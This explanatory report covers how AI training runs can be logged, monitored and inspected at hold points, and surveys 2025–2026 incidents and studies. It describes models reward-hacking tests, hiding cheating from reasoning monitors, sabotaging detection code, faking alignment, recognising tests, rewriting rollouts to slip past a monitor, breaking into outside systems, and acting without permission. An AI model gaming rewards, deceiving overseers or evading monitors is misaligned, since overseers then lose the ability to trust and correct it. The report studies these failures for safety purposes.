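The last row refers to Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees, or FlexHEG. A second processor would sit beside the AI chip in a sealed case and could record the contents of the AI chip's memory or control which other chips it communicates with. If someone opened the case, the device would disable the AI chip. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Building equally strong protection into the AI chips might take three to five years, and the new chips would then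 need time to replace the old ones.

These estimates are optimistic because they assume political support comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Scher and Thiergart report low confidence in most of them. Baker and colleagues found that most of the specific technical problems were receiving little or no attention in early 2025. They expect states could get around both on-chip and external monitoring until researchers make substantial progress. The zero-knowledge design from June 2026 would also require a wait, since its designers expect even a first version to take about three years.

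Simpler devices may be available sooner. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration of their edge tap in a few months, though security specialists would still need to test it. Existing enclaves could also help a regulator check a company that is unlikely to attack its own chips. Neither would give one state much assurance about a determined rival.

Physical access can make up for some of the missing technology. Inspectors could read the code and watch the machines, or stay on site throughout the run, but this would expose more of the trainer's secrets. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews need no new hardware, but they work only if someone who knows about a secret run is willing to reveal it or unable to hide it.

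Waiting for the strongest devices also means losing evidence about training runs that happen in the meantime, because a secure processor installed in 2030 can't show what a chip did in 2027. For those runs, a verifier would have to rely on whatever checkpoints, commitments and simpler monitoring records the trainer and inspectors had kept.

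## Recording what reinforcement learning rewarded

Most of the checks described so far need a list of training data that the trainer can commit to in advance, and reinforcement learning has no such list. But a verifier can't ignore this stage, because a model may learn to cheat its grader during it.

### Why the run won't repeat

A language model generates text one token at a time, computing a probability for every possible next token and using a random number to pick one. Suppose the next token is "yes" if the random number falls below the probability of "yes", and "no" otherwise. If the trainer's GPU computes that probability as 0.412376, the verifier's GPU computes it as 0.412374, and the random number is 0.412375, the trainer gets "yes" and the verifier gets "no". Every later token depends on this one, so the two rollouts can end in different answers. A rounding difference changes the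 weights slightly in pre-training, but in reinforcement learning it can also change the training data.

Even with exact arithmetic, a rerun would not reproduce the external systems that training relied on. A model may search the web or query a database during a rollout, and a year later the pages will have changed. The grader may be a model that scores the same answer 7 one time and 8 the next, and its owner may have replaced it since.

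Rollouts can take anywhere from seconds to hours, so large systems often let the machines that generate them keep using old weights while other machines update the model. A long rollout might begin with the weights from update 500 and finish with those from update 503. The order in which rollouts finish then determines which ones are batched together, and reusing the same random seed does not reproduce that order.

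The update compares rollouts with each other, so the reward for one attempt affects how the update treats the others. In a simple version, the model makes four attempts at a task and gets rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The average is 0.5, so the update makes the two successful attempts more likely and the other two less likely, each with a strength of 0.5. If the grader had given the last attempt 0, the average would be 0.25. The update would then make the first attempt more likely with a strength of 0.75, and the other three less likely with a strength of 0.25 each.

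The update also corrects for tokens generated with older weights. If a token's probability was 0.25 when the model generated it and is 0.30 now, the token counts 0.30/0.25 = 1.2 times as much. To check the effect of a single rollout, a verifier therefore needs the other rollouts' rewards and the probabilities its tokens had when the model generated them.

### What to log

If the trainer saved the rollouts, the verifier doesn't have to generate them again. Once the text and rewards are on record, they are ordinary training data, and the trainer can commit to them in a Merkle tree after each update. A useful log would contain:

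| What the trainer records | What the verifier can do with it |
|---|---|
| Prompt and version of the task's code | Confirm that the trainer declared this task |
| Every sampled token and its probability | Compare the probabilities with the committed model's |
| Model version behind each stretch of text | Load the right weights |
| Sampling settings and random seed | Check that chance chose the tokens |
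| Everything the tools returned | Reconstruct what the model had read at each point |
| Exact grader input, grader version and reward | Score the rollout again |
| The update that used the rollout, or the reason for discarding it | Redo the update and look for selective discarding |

The exact grader input is easy to overlook. If a developer intends to send the grader only the final answer but a bug sends something else as well, the design documents will be wrong about what the grader received.

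Discarded rollouts matter because a trainer could generate a thousand genuine rollouts and train only on the ten that teach the behaviour it wants, and those ten would pass every check on individual rollouts.

### Checking a rollout without repeating it

The verifier can run the recorded text through the committed model and compare the resulting probabilities with those in the log. This is much faster than generating the text, because the model can process all the tokens at once when they are already known. If the trainer used a different model, the probabilities should differ by more than rounding error.

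*TOPLOC* (2025) describes a related check on the model's activations. It was designed to let customers check whether a provider ran the promised model, but it also suits rollouts. Every 32 tokens, the provider takes the 128 largest activation values and encodes them in a polynomial with 128 coefficients. The verifier recomputes the activations from the text and compares them with the encoded values, allowing for some differences between GPUs.

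*Towards Anonymous Neural Network Inference* (2025), a paper on using AI models privately, reports that checking the record takes about a hundredth of the time needed to run the model again and detects changes to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision. The record takes up 258 bytes per 32 tokens, about a thousandth of the space needed to store the raw final activations of a Llama model with 8 billion weights for the same text. Zero-knowledge proofs would provide stronger evidence but, according to the same paper, require 100 to 10,000 times as much computation as the original run.

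Storage is not a major obstacle. A run that generated ten trillion tokens would need 80 TB, at four bytes for each token and four for its probability, and the TOPLOC records would need about another 80 TB. By comparison, full checkpoints of the 405-billion-weight model at every thousandth step took 570 TB in the earlier example. The verifier also needs the weights that generated each rollout, but it can rebuild versions between checkpoints by redoing the updates from the logged rollouts.

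Matching probabilities don't prove that the model wrote the text. A trainer could write a rollout by hand, run the committed model over it and log the probabilities accurately. TOPLOC has the same weakness, since the activations depend only on the text and the model. A handwritten rollout would probably contain many tokens that the model considers unlikely, which might reveal the forgery. The random seed allows a stricter check, provided the trainer committed to it before generating the text. The verifier can use the seed and the probabilities to work out which token the computer should have chosen at each position. An occasional mismatch could be a rounding difference, as in the "yes" and "no" example, but hundreds in one rollout would be hard to explain.

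The verifier can then score the rollout again. If the grader is a program, such as a set of software tests, it should give the same reward. If the grader is a model, the verifier needs the same version and should compare averages over many rollouts. A match confirms that the declared grader gave the reward, but if the model cheated on the tests, the rollout will get the full reward again.

Finally, the verifier can redo the update from the logged rollouts, rewards and old probabilities. As with any replay, matching results on different hardware is difficult. The tool outputs remain the weakest part of the record. The verifier must trust the trainer's account of what a website returned, unless the site signed its response or an independent device, such as the edge tap that Cankaya and colleagues propose, hashed the traffic.

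### Reading rollouts during a live run

A perfectly recorded run can still reward cheating, so someone has to read the rollouts. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they act, which makes this easier. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, a study OpenAI published in March 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used an older model, GPT-4o, to read rollouts from one of the company's most advanced models while it trained. The model being trained had to change code so that it passed a set of tests.

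During the run, the model learned to pass tests without doing the work, either by ending the program before all the tests had run or by raising an error that made the testing software skip them. Both tricks spread to nearly all the training environments (the simulated settings in which the model works on its tasks). The team fixed the underlying bugs each time, and the cheating quickly declined.

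Simple text searches could find these two tricks afterwards, so the team could measure how many cases the monitor had caught. A monitor given only the model's actions and outputs caught 60%, and one also given the reasoning caught 95%. The difference was larger for ending the program early (40% and 93%). These percentages don't account for tricks that nobody noticed. The monitor also flagged some less common tricks, such as recovering the reference solution from leftover files and replacing a whole software library to falsify its checks. Of the two common tricks, researchers noticed the early exit at the same time as the monitor, but the monitor found the skipped tests first.

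By the time the team fixed each bug, the model had already received rewards for cheating. Someone could work out which updates had reinforced the cheating by counting the affected rollouts in a log, but probably not by examining the finished model.

In a separate experiment with a less advanced model, the team lowered the reward whenever a monitor flagged the model's reasoning as a plan to cheat. At first, this improved the model's work. With more training, however, the model learned to cheat without mentioning it in its reasoning, and the monitor missed almost all of the remaining cheating. In one rollout, the model reasoned about ordinary debugging and then removed the check from a test. The monitor was given only the reasoning, so one that was also given the actions might have done better. Even so, OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) advises developers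 not to apply strong training pressure to a model's reasoning.

### Graders that saw the reasoning

A developer that wants to rely on a model's reasoning as evidence should therefore not show that reasoning to the grader. In December 2025, Anthropic updated its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which reports tests of the model, to clarify that it had continued its practice of not training on the model's reasoning (Anthropic, 2025).

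Four months later, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) disclosed that a technical error had exposed the model's reasoning to the reward code in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes (rollouts) for Claude Mythos Preview. The error affected three kinds of task: operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. It also affected the training of two models already in public use, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic gives the 8% figure only for Mythos Preview, but Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later applied it to all three models.

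This was not the first such fault. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT means chain of thought, a model's reasoning) describes a separate error that exposed the reasoning of Opus 4.6 in fewer than 0.01% of training episodes, mostly near the end of training. Graders had also seen the reasoning of an older model, Claude Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic hadn't clearly decided whether to avoid this. A commenter on the same piece adds that the problem affected 7.8% of episodes for the later Claude Opus 4.7, and far fewer for Opus 4.8.

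Anthropic states that in some cases the reasoning also reached preference models, which are AI graders that judge the quality of an answer. Such a grader could easily mark down a rollout in which the model announced that it was going to cheat. Another commenter doubted that the exposure had any effect, because the reasoning couldn't have changed the reward if the grader only checked whether the model had completed an office task. That objection would hold if all the graders had been simple programs.

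Anthropic doesn't know whether the exposure significantly changed Mythos Preview's reasoning. When researchers replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, it solved the problems just as well, so it probably wasn't hiding information in the wording. Results from two other models are less reassuring. In one test, a model has to carry out a secret side task without alerting a monitor. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that Opus 4.6 mentioned the secret task in its reasoning 26% of the time, compared with 74% for Opus 4.5. One would expect such a drop if training had punished revealing thoughts, but the two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

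The company also had reason to be cautious because it begins each model's training with reasoning written by earlier models, which could pass habits from one model to the next. Redwood Research suspects that this and similar indirect effects influenced the models' reasoning more than the accident did. It mainly criticizes the company's process, because practice and actual training had differed for several models before anyone noticed.

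### What OpenAI could establish afterwards

OpenAI found the same kind of mistake by building a system to detect automatically whether graders could see a model's reasoning, then running it on records of past training. Some of the AI graders for several recent models had seen the reasoning. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines OpenAI's account of what followed.

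OpenAI concluded that the exposure was unlikely to have had substantial effects, because the affected graders gave similar rewards whether or not they had access to the reasoning. A score for how well a monitor could understand the model from its reasoning also stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. OpenAI repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on this score, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

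The reviewer mostly agrees, and estimates that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern he would otherwise have had about releasing the models. The evidence rules out a large and obvious effect, but he describes a smaller one that would fit all the published results.

The affected grader scored 1.5% of the rollouts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. If the model's reasoning mentioned a wish to gain power in 0.1% of these, and the grader lowered the reward only in those cases, the penalty would affect 15 rollouts per million. (The review gives a figure ten times as high, which would be correct if the rate were 1%.) The model might learn to stop mentioning such wishes while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same, so the monitoring score wouldn't change.

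The comparison of graders couldn't exclude this either. OpenAI found that graders with and without access to the reasoning agreed about as often as two graders without access whose instructions differed slightly. If the two graders without access disagreed 3% of the time, for example, an extra 1% disagreement could go unnoticed. Small effects may also add up over so much training. The reviewer guesses that the whole run might have involved ten trillion tokens, in which case 15 rollouts in a million would come to about 150 million tokens.

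OpenAI also tested how much pressure it takes to change a model's reasoning. In all but one experiment, more samples were affected than in any of the released models, and the properties the team measured did not change substantially. The reviewer finds this convincing for those properties, such as how confident the reasoning sounds. But a habit of rarely mentioning bad intentions might respond to training at a different speed.

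He puts the chance that the models learned to suppress such statements at roughly 3%. Even if they did, he thinks their reasoning would probably reveal an attempt to do serious damage. Losing evidence about the earlier model might matter more. If an intermediate version had sometimes admitted to bad intentions, and training stopped the admissions without changing the intentions, nobody could learn this from the finished model. Saved rollouts from before and during the affected stages could show whether such statements appeared and when they stopped.

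OpenAI answered the most important questions after seeing a draft of the review, but some of its claims rest on evidence it hasn't shared. The reviewer says the case would not convince a reader who assumed the company reported only favourable results. If the trainer had committed to its rollout logs during training, an outside auditor could choose a random sample of them and repeat the grader comparison.

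### How many grader inputs to read

Redwood Research argues that Anthropic could have caught its larger fault by reading 100 random grader inputs. If a fault affects 8% of them, the chance that a sample of 100 contains none is

0.92¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0002

or about 1 in 4,000. Just 36 inputs would give a 95% chance of including an affected one. The person reading them would also have to know that the reasoning shouldn't be there, which may have been part of the problem.

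The smaller fault is much harder to find this way. If it affected 0.01% of the inputs, a sample of 100 would have only a 1% chance of including one:

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.01

The auditor would need to read about 30,000 grader inputs to have a 95% chance of finding one that contains text from the reasoning. A program can search that many, but it needs the exact input that each grader received.

Choosing which parts of the run to sample also helps. If all the affected episodes fell in the last 1% of the run, they would make up 1% of the episodes there, and 100 inputs from that stretch would have a 63% chance of including at least one. Redwood Research suggests looking more closely at the end of training anyway, because it may influence the final model more. If a bug is in the code for one kind of task, it may affect every rollout of that kind, so an auditor should read a few inputs from each environment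 as well as a random sample of the whole run.

### Altering only the reasoning

An auditor can also test whether the reasoning affects the reward. Redwood Research suggests taking random rollouts, changing only the reasoning, and running the grader again. If the grader is a deterministic program, a single changed reward proves that the grader's output depends on the reasoning.

Testing an AI grader takes more repetitions because it can give the same rollout different scores. Suppose these scores have a standard deviation of 1 point on a ten-point scale. The difference between one score for the original rollout and one for the altered version then has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If the altered reasoning lowers the average score by 0.1 points, the auditor needs about 1,800 pairs of scores before this effect is three times the standard error. An effect of 0.01 points would take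 about 180,000 pairs.

An auditor who alters a model's reasoning to test whether it affects the reward should do more than replace one harmless passage with another, because the grader may react only to admissions of cheating. The auditor should also insert sentences such as "I can't solve this, so I'll fake the result". Even if the reward doesn't change, the grader may have seen the reasoning and ignored it in the cases tested. The auditor can check the logged input to see whether it included the reasoning.

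Redwood Research estimates that noticing the larger fault should have taken someone a few hours, and that building a fairly reliable check on new environments would have taken a couple of weeks. These are an outsider's guesses about another company's software, but even several times as much work would be small compared with training a model.

### Monitoring since 2025

Developers now monitor more than coding tasks. OpenAI describes reading a model's reasoning, during both training and use, as one of several layers of protection. Anthropic checks environments for exploitable flaws before training, then monitors episodes during training. Before training Mythos Preview, Anthropic found and fixed many problems in the environments but missed others.

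Anthropic tested a main component of its training monitor on a set of realistic tricks for gaining undeserved rewards. The component detected about 90% of the tricks often enough that they would count as a severe problem if they arose in training. The tricks it missed included doing only the part of a task that the grader would check, and stating a wrong answer so confidently that an AI grader accepted it.

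Anthropic then had Mythos Preview rewrite rollouts to make the tricks less obvious. After one attempt, the monitor still flagged all of them as severe. When the model was given the monitor's reasoning and up to 50 attempts, about 40% of the tricks fell below the threshold. Anthropic considers this second test unrealistically hard because it doesn't train the model against the monitor. However, it does fix flaws that the monitor finds, and Baker, Huizinga and colleagues warn that such fixes could gradually favour tricks that a monitor can't detect. They had found no evidence of this in their own work.

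Some monitoring covers activations as well as text. While training Opus 4.6, Anthropic tracked activations associated with being tested and found them in about 1 in 1,000 reinforcement learning transcripts. In most of these, the model also wrote that it suspected a test. For Opus 4.8, activations indicated that the model was aware of being graded in about 5% of the sampled episodes, even when neither the prompt nor the response mentioned grading. A text-only log would not have recorded this. To look for it later, an auditor would need the weights from that point in training to run the recorded text through the model again.

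A model's reasoning may become misleading even if the grader never sees it. Golechha, Black and Bloom, at the UK AI Security Institute, compared two reinforcement learning runs in which models learned to exploit flaws in coding tasks despite instructions not to. One run included a KL penalty, a common setting that discourages a model from straying far from its original behaviour. The model in that run learned to cheat while its reasoning suggested otherwise, whereas the model trained without the penalty reasoned openly about cheating. Two runs are too few to generalise from, but auditors have reason to check the training settings even when the grader saw none of the reasoning.

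## Inspecting the model at set points during training

A log of rollouts records what reinforcement learning rewarded. To find out how the model would behave in other situations, someone has to test the model itself, ideally while the training state still exists. Similarly, a building inspector has to check the steel inside a concrete wall before builders pour the concrete, because it will cover the steel.

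### Hold points in nuclear engineering

US nuclear regulations turn this into a formal rule. Appendix B to Part 50 sets quality requirements for nuclear power plants. Its Criterion X, on inspection, provides for mandatory hold points, where work must stop until a designated representative has inspected it and agreed that it can continue. The plant's documents must name these points in advance. The inspector can't be the person who did the work, but may represent the company responsible for the plant.

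If inspecting the product is impossible or would do more harm than good, the company must monitor the methods, equipment and people involved in making it. If neither inspection nor monitoring is enough alone, Criterion X requires both.

A large training run needs both inspection of checkpoints and evidence from the training process. An inspector can test the saved checkpoint at step 60,000, but not the overwritten states between checkpoints. Evidence about those states has to come from replays, hashes and monitoring of rollouts. Training has one advantage over concrete, because an inspector can copy a checkpoint and do anything to the copy, including training it to be dangerous, without affecting the run.

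### A hold point in a training run

Suppose the example run of 100,000 steps has hold points every 10,000 steps and has just reached step 60,000. The procedure could go like this:

1. **Freeze and commit.** The trainer stops the run, saves the full training state and publishes its hash. The inspector reveals the tests only afterwards.
2. **Test.** The inspector loads a copy and checks, for example, whether the model helps with crimes, lies about its work, cheats on impossible tasks or recognises that it is in a test.
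3. **Compare.** The inspector runs the same tests, with the same software, on the checkpoint from step 50,000.
4. **Decide.** Someone other than the training team compares the results with limits set before the run. They can let training continue, require changes, send it back to an earlier checkpoint or end it.
5. **Record.** The trainer adds the test inputs, answers, scores and reasons for the decision to the committed record, whether or not the model passed.
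6. **Resume.** Training restarts from the committed state. The verifier checks that the next segment's starting hash matches, because otherwise the trainer could show the inspector a harmless model and carry on training a different one.

Comparing checkpoints can reveal a problem that a fixed limit would miss. Suppose the limit for harmful answers is 5%. Out of 1,000 requests, the checkpoint from step 50,000 gives 12 harmful answers and the one from step 60,000 gives 40. Both pass, but the rate has more than tripled. The difference is 2.8 percentage points with a standard error of about 0.7, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, and the inspector should find out what the model learned between the two checkpoints.

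A model that gives no harmful answers to 1,000 independent requests could still answer about 0.3% of such requests harmfully, because a model with that rate would pass the test about 5% of the time (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At that rate, a million similar requests from customers would produce about 3,000 harmful answers.

### Changes that a final test would miss

Some traits, such as a model's recognition that it is being tested (evaluation awareness), change a great deal during a single run. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental run. By editing models' reasoning, they also found that making models more aware of a test reduced hidden rule-breaking and making them less aware increased it.

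The same test can therefore measure different things at different points in a run. Suppose a model breaks a rule 10% of the time when it doesn't recognise a test, and never when it does. If it recognises 2% of tests, the inspector would measure 9.8% rule-breaking, and if it recognises 20.6%, the inspector would measure 7.9%. The inspector would report that rule-breaking had fallen by about a fifth, although the model's behaviour outside tests hadn't changed.

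Anthropic looked for this trait inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it also released in September 2025. It compared earlier and later snapshots from the model's post-training, using a concept-finding tool like the one tested in *AuditBench*. Some of the concepts that grew most on prompts that test for misbehaviour were about fake or suspicious content. When the researchers suppressed such concepts in the final model, it behaved somewhat worse in some tests, though not clearly worse than Anthropic's earlier models. The final model therefore scored well partly because it recognised the tests. Without the earlier snapshot, Anthropic could still have found the concepts but could not have seen that they grew during post-training.

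The most striking evidence for inspecting a model partway through training comes from an experiment Anthropic published in November 2025. The researchers took a pre-trained model and gave it documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew allowed such cheating. One trick was to end the program early, as OpenAI's model had done.

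The researchers tested the model throughout this training for other kinds of misbehaviour that the tasks did not reward. All of them rose sharply when the model learned to cheat. When the researchers later asked it to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. When they asked about its goals, its reasoning showed it pretending to be well-behaved in half of its responses.

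Ordinary safety training then made the model behave well in conversations that resembled the training, but it still misbehaved in more complex tasks. An inspector who asked it ordinary questions after this training would probably have passed it, but comparing checkpoints from just before and just after it learned to cheat would have clearly shown the change.

The experiment also shows why a record of cheating can't replace a test of the model. In another version, the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It still cheated almost all the time, but the other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. The two versions would have had similar counts of cheating in their logs but produced very different models. Because the researchers deliberately made cheating easy to learn, the change may be less sudden in an ordinary run.

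Developers already make similar comparisons between successive models. For *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI gave models the hardest tasks from a cybersecurity test and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, while its successor, GPT-6 Astra, tried in none. OpenAI doesn't give the number of tests, but if there were 100, Astra's true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3%.

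According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had done, and more inclined to act without permission. OpenAI cancelled the release but hopes to use the same base model (the model before reinforcement learning) for further runs. In effect, OpenAI went back to an earlier checkpoint, which was possible only because it had kept one.

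### What an inspection can miss

An early checkpoint may pass a test because it isn't yet capable of the behaviour being tested. For example, a model can't plant a flaw in working code before it learns to write working code, and one fresh from pre-training may not follow instructions. Inspectors can partly solve this by briefly fine-tuning a copy of the checkpoint. Under OpenAI's original safety rules, summarised in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, the company would fine-tune a model for dangerous abilities before testing it. In the UK sandbagging game, training on a single correct answer restored abilities that the models had been hiding. But inspectors can't use a short fine-tuning run to find out what the model would learn in another 40,000 training steps.

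Tests also miss problems that nobody has thought of. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) reports that staff using a new long-running model saw failures that the company's existing tests didn't cover. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from these failures. If a trainer has kept old checkpoints, an inspector can run such tests on them to find when a fault began. With 100 checkpoints, the same halving search that settles disputed replays would need only seven tests, provided the fault persisted once it appeared.

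Passing an inspection doesn't show what will happen in the next segment of training. A model could pass every test at step 60,000 and learn to cheat at step 60,500. More frequent hold points reduce the amount of training that can go wrong unnoticed, but someone still has to monitor the training between them.

OpenAI describes such a system in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Detectors examine the model's activations at every token and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated checks, which also examine its actions and available reasoning. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a problem. If the alert concerns a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to show that it is false before they are expected to pause the activity. The activity could therefore continue for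 about an hour after the system first detected the problem.

IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that OpenAI can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a command. The command goes to the system that runs the models, so individual experiments don't need their own off switches.

The hardest objection to answer is that a model may behave well only because it recognises the test. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, reports that in September 2026 OpenAI suggested measuring this recognition and setting limits that would block a run. This makes sense, because a good score means little if the model usually knows it is in a test. But penalising the model for mentioning tests is a risky way to reduce recognition, because it may simply stop mentioning them, just as OpenAI's earlier model learned to leave cheating out of its reasoning. It would be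 safer to make the tests more realistic, or to suppress the relevant activations as Anthropic did.

Inspection also takes time and computing power. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds about 20% to the computation needed to run the monitored models. Stopping a cluster adds more overhead. Ten one-day hold points would have extended Olmo 3's main training from 47 days to 57, an increase of 21%.

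A trainer could instead continue training while the inspector tests a copy, then discard the new steps if the copy fails. If each inspection takes a day and one in twenty fails, the expected loss over ten inspections is half a day of training. This seems reasonable in pre-training, where the model only predicts text. But reinforcement learning runs should stop during inspection, because the model may be running programs or using a network, and going back to an old checkpoint doesn't undo what it did outside the cluster.

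### How far apart to put the inspections

The simplest rule is to inspect after a fixed number of steps. If a behaviour appears for only 3,000 steps before later training hides it, and the inspections are 10,000 steps apart, the chance of catching it is 30%, assuming it is equally likely to start anywhere between two inspections. A dishonest trainer who knows the schedule can lower that chance to zero, so the verifier should order some inspections at random moments, like the snapshots on Shavit's chips.

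Developers' early safety rules scheduled tests by computation instead of training steps. OpenAI's first framework called for tests at least once per doubling of effective computation, a measure that also accounts for better training methods. Google DeepMind chose a sixfold increase or three months of fine-tuning, as Albergotti (2024) reports in *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models*.

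Suppose every step of the example run takes the same amount of computation, and the test points are counted back from the end. Testing at each doubling of computation puts tests at steps 100,000, 50,000, 25,000, 12,500 and so on. Testing at each sixfold increase puts them at about 100,000, 16,700 and 2,800. Even under the stricter doubling rule, nobody would inspect the model between steps 50,000 and 100,000, such as at step 60,000.

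*A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* argues for the shorter interval because one important ability, learning from examples in the prompt, emerged fully over a fivefold increase in computation. A threefold increase or less might therefore be enough to change how dangerous a model is. By this reasoning, DeepMind's sixfold interval was too wide, although one ability is weak evidence for a general rule.

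Computation is an especially poor guide to when to test a model during fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which can change its behaviour very quickly. Olmo 3 spent about nine days on these stages after 47 days of earlier training. If computation grew in proportion to time, it rose by only 19% in those nine days, so neither rule would have required a test before the stages ended, and nor would DeepMind's separate three-month limit.

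Inspectors could instead wait for a measured change in the model. Appendix H to Part 50 of the US nuclear regulations, "Reactor Vessel Material Surveillance Program Requirements", offers a precedent (NRC, *Part Index*). Neutrons gradually make a reactor vessel's steel more brittle. Operators can't cut up the vessel to measure this, so they keep samples of the steel inside the reactor and remove them for testing over its lifetime. The more brittle they expect the steel to become, the more samples they have to test.

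On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed something similar for AI. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before their models passed agreed levels of ability, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The first level would depend on whether developers could reliably monitor the model. Alongside other tests, the main measure would be perplexity, which is *e* to the power *L*, where *L* is the average loss. It falls as the model gets better at predicting text. A drop in loss from 2.0 to 1.9 lowers perplexity from about 7.4 to 6.7.

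Perplexity is easy to calculate at every checkpoint. However, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, considers it hard to compare between companies and unable to show gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published values also come from its own internal code, so outsiders can't check them. The measure would probably work best in pre-training, because a model that later learns to cheat its grader may show little change in how well it predicts ordinary text.

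For reinforcement learning, it would be better to combine short fixed intervals with triggers from the monitoring system. A run could stop when the number of suspected cheats doubles or when the model starts mentioning tests much more often. In Anthropic's experiment, a trigger set off by the first successful cheats would have stopped training at about the time the other misbehaviour began to rise.

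### OpenAI's pauses and safety cases

Developers have long accepted in principle that bad test results might require them to stop. In 2023, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* recommended that companies set risk limits in advance and be prepared to pause development if the required safeguards weren't ready. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed company policies for *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found similar conditions. The policies typically also called for tests during training.

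In 2026, OpenAI stopped some of its runs. In July, its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development at this level, even if OpenAI does not plan to release the model.

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer while it tested the safeguards and studied the models' behaviour in smaller runs. It restarted the large run on 28 August but continued to hold back some smaller experiments. On 20 September, a model in training exploited a faulty network setting and gained limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable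 models for 11 days, according to IT之家.

These pauses worked like hold points in some ways, since training stopped until OpenAI had met certain conditions. But OpenAI paused in response to incidents and early warnings, not on a schedule. It set some of the conditions for restarting only after training had stopped, and decided for itself when it had met them. Its August and September statements describe new security controls in some detail but give no test results for successive checkpoints of the large run. Outsiders can see that OpenAI delayed the run at considerable cost, but can't tell from these statements how the model changed during training.

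On 29 September, OpenAI proposed a more regular procedure based on safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes these as structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular setting. Older safety-critical industries have long used them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extended the idea to decisions about developing a model, including its training and fine-tuning.

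OpenAI has proposed that developers write a safety case before starting a major reinforcement learning run, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. Several senior people would review the safety case, including a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any of them could veto the run. If nobody responded to a serious alert in time, the run would pause automatically. In their performance reviews, the managers in charge of a run would also answer for its safety case and any incidents.

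Two of the recommendations would especially help anyone investigating a run later. The developer would store records of what its agents did in a form that nobody can edit or overwrite, and track where each model's output went, such as into another model's training data or grades. If an inspector then found that the model at step 60,000 was deceptive, the developer could trace and remove what that model had contributed elsewhere, which inspecting the original run alone would not reveal.

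The proposal lets the managers responsible for a run take part in approving it, whereas Criterion X bars people from inspecting their own work. The separate vetoes help because a research manager can't approve a run over a safety objection, but all the reviewers work for the same company. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says it can't yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

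By November, OpenAI had started using hold points between stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model can move from research to use by employees, and another before public release. The company also tests during training how well monitors can follow the model's reasoning and actions, but it doesn't describe any fixed points within a run at which training must stop.

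Anthropic has delayed the pre-training of new advanced models by six weeks. According to InfoCom, the company said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident.

### Outside evaluators

These inspections would be more credible if someone from outside the company carried them out. In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators about as much access as its own employees have, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

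Anthropic began giving METR employee-level access in October, starting with six people. They have company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly like that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't block their findings, but it can remove narrowly defined kinds of information. METR can publicly object to a removal without revealing what was removed. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to speak to the team as they would to colleagues.

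METR's staff can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Without knowing the architecture, they can't replay a segment of training to check it, though they may still be able to test a checkpoint's behaviour. Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

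OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms:

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Access or limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with selected training checkpoints and data |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Samples of checkpoints, rollouts and monitoring records |
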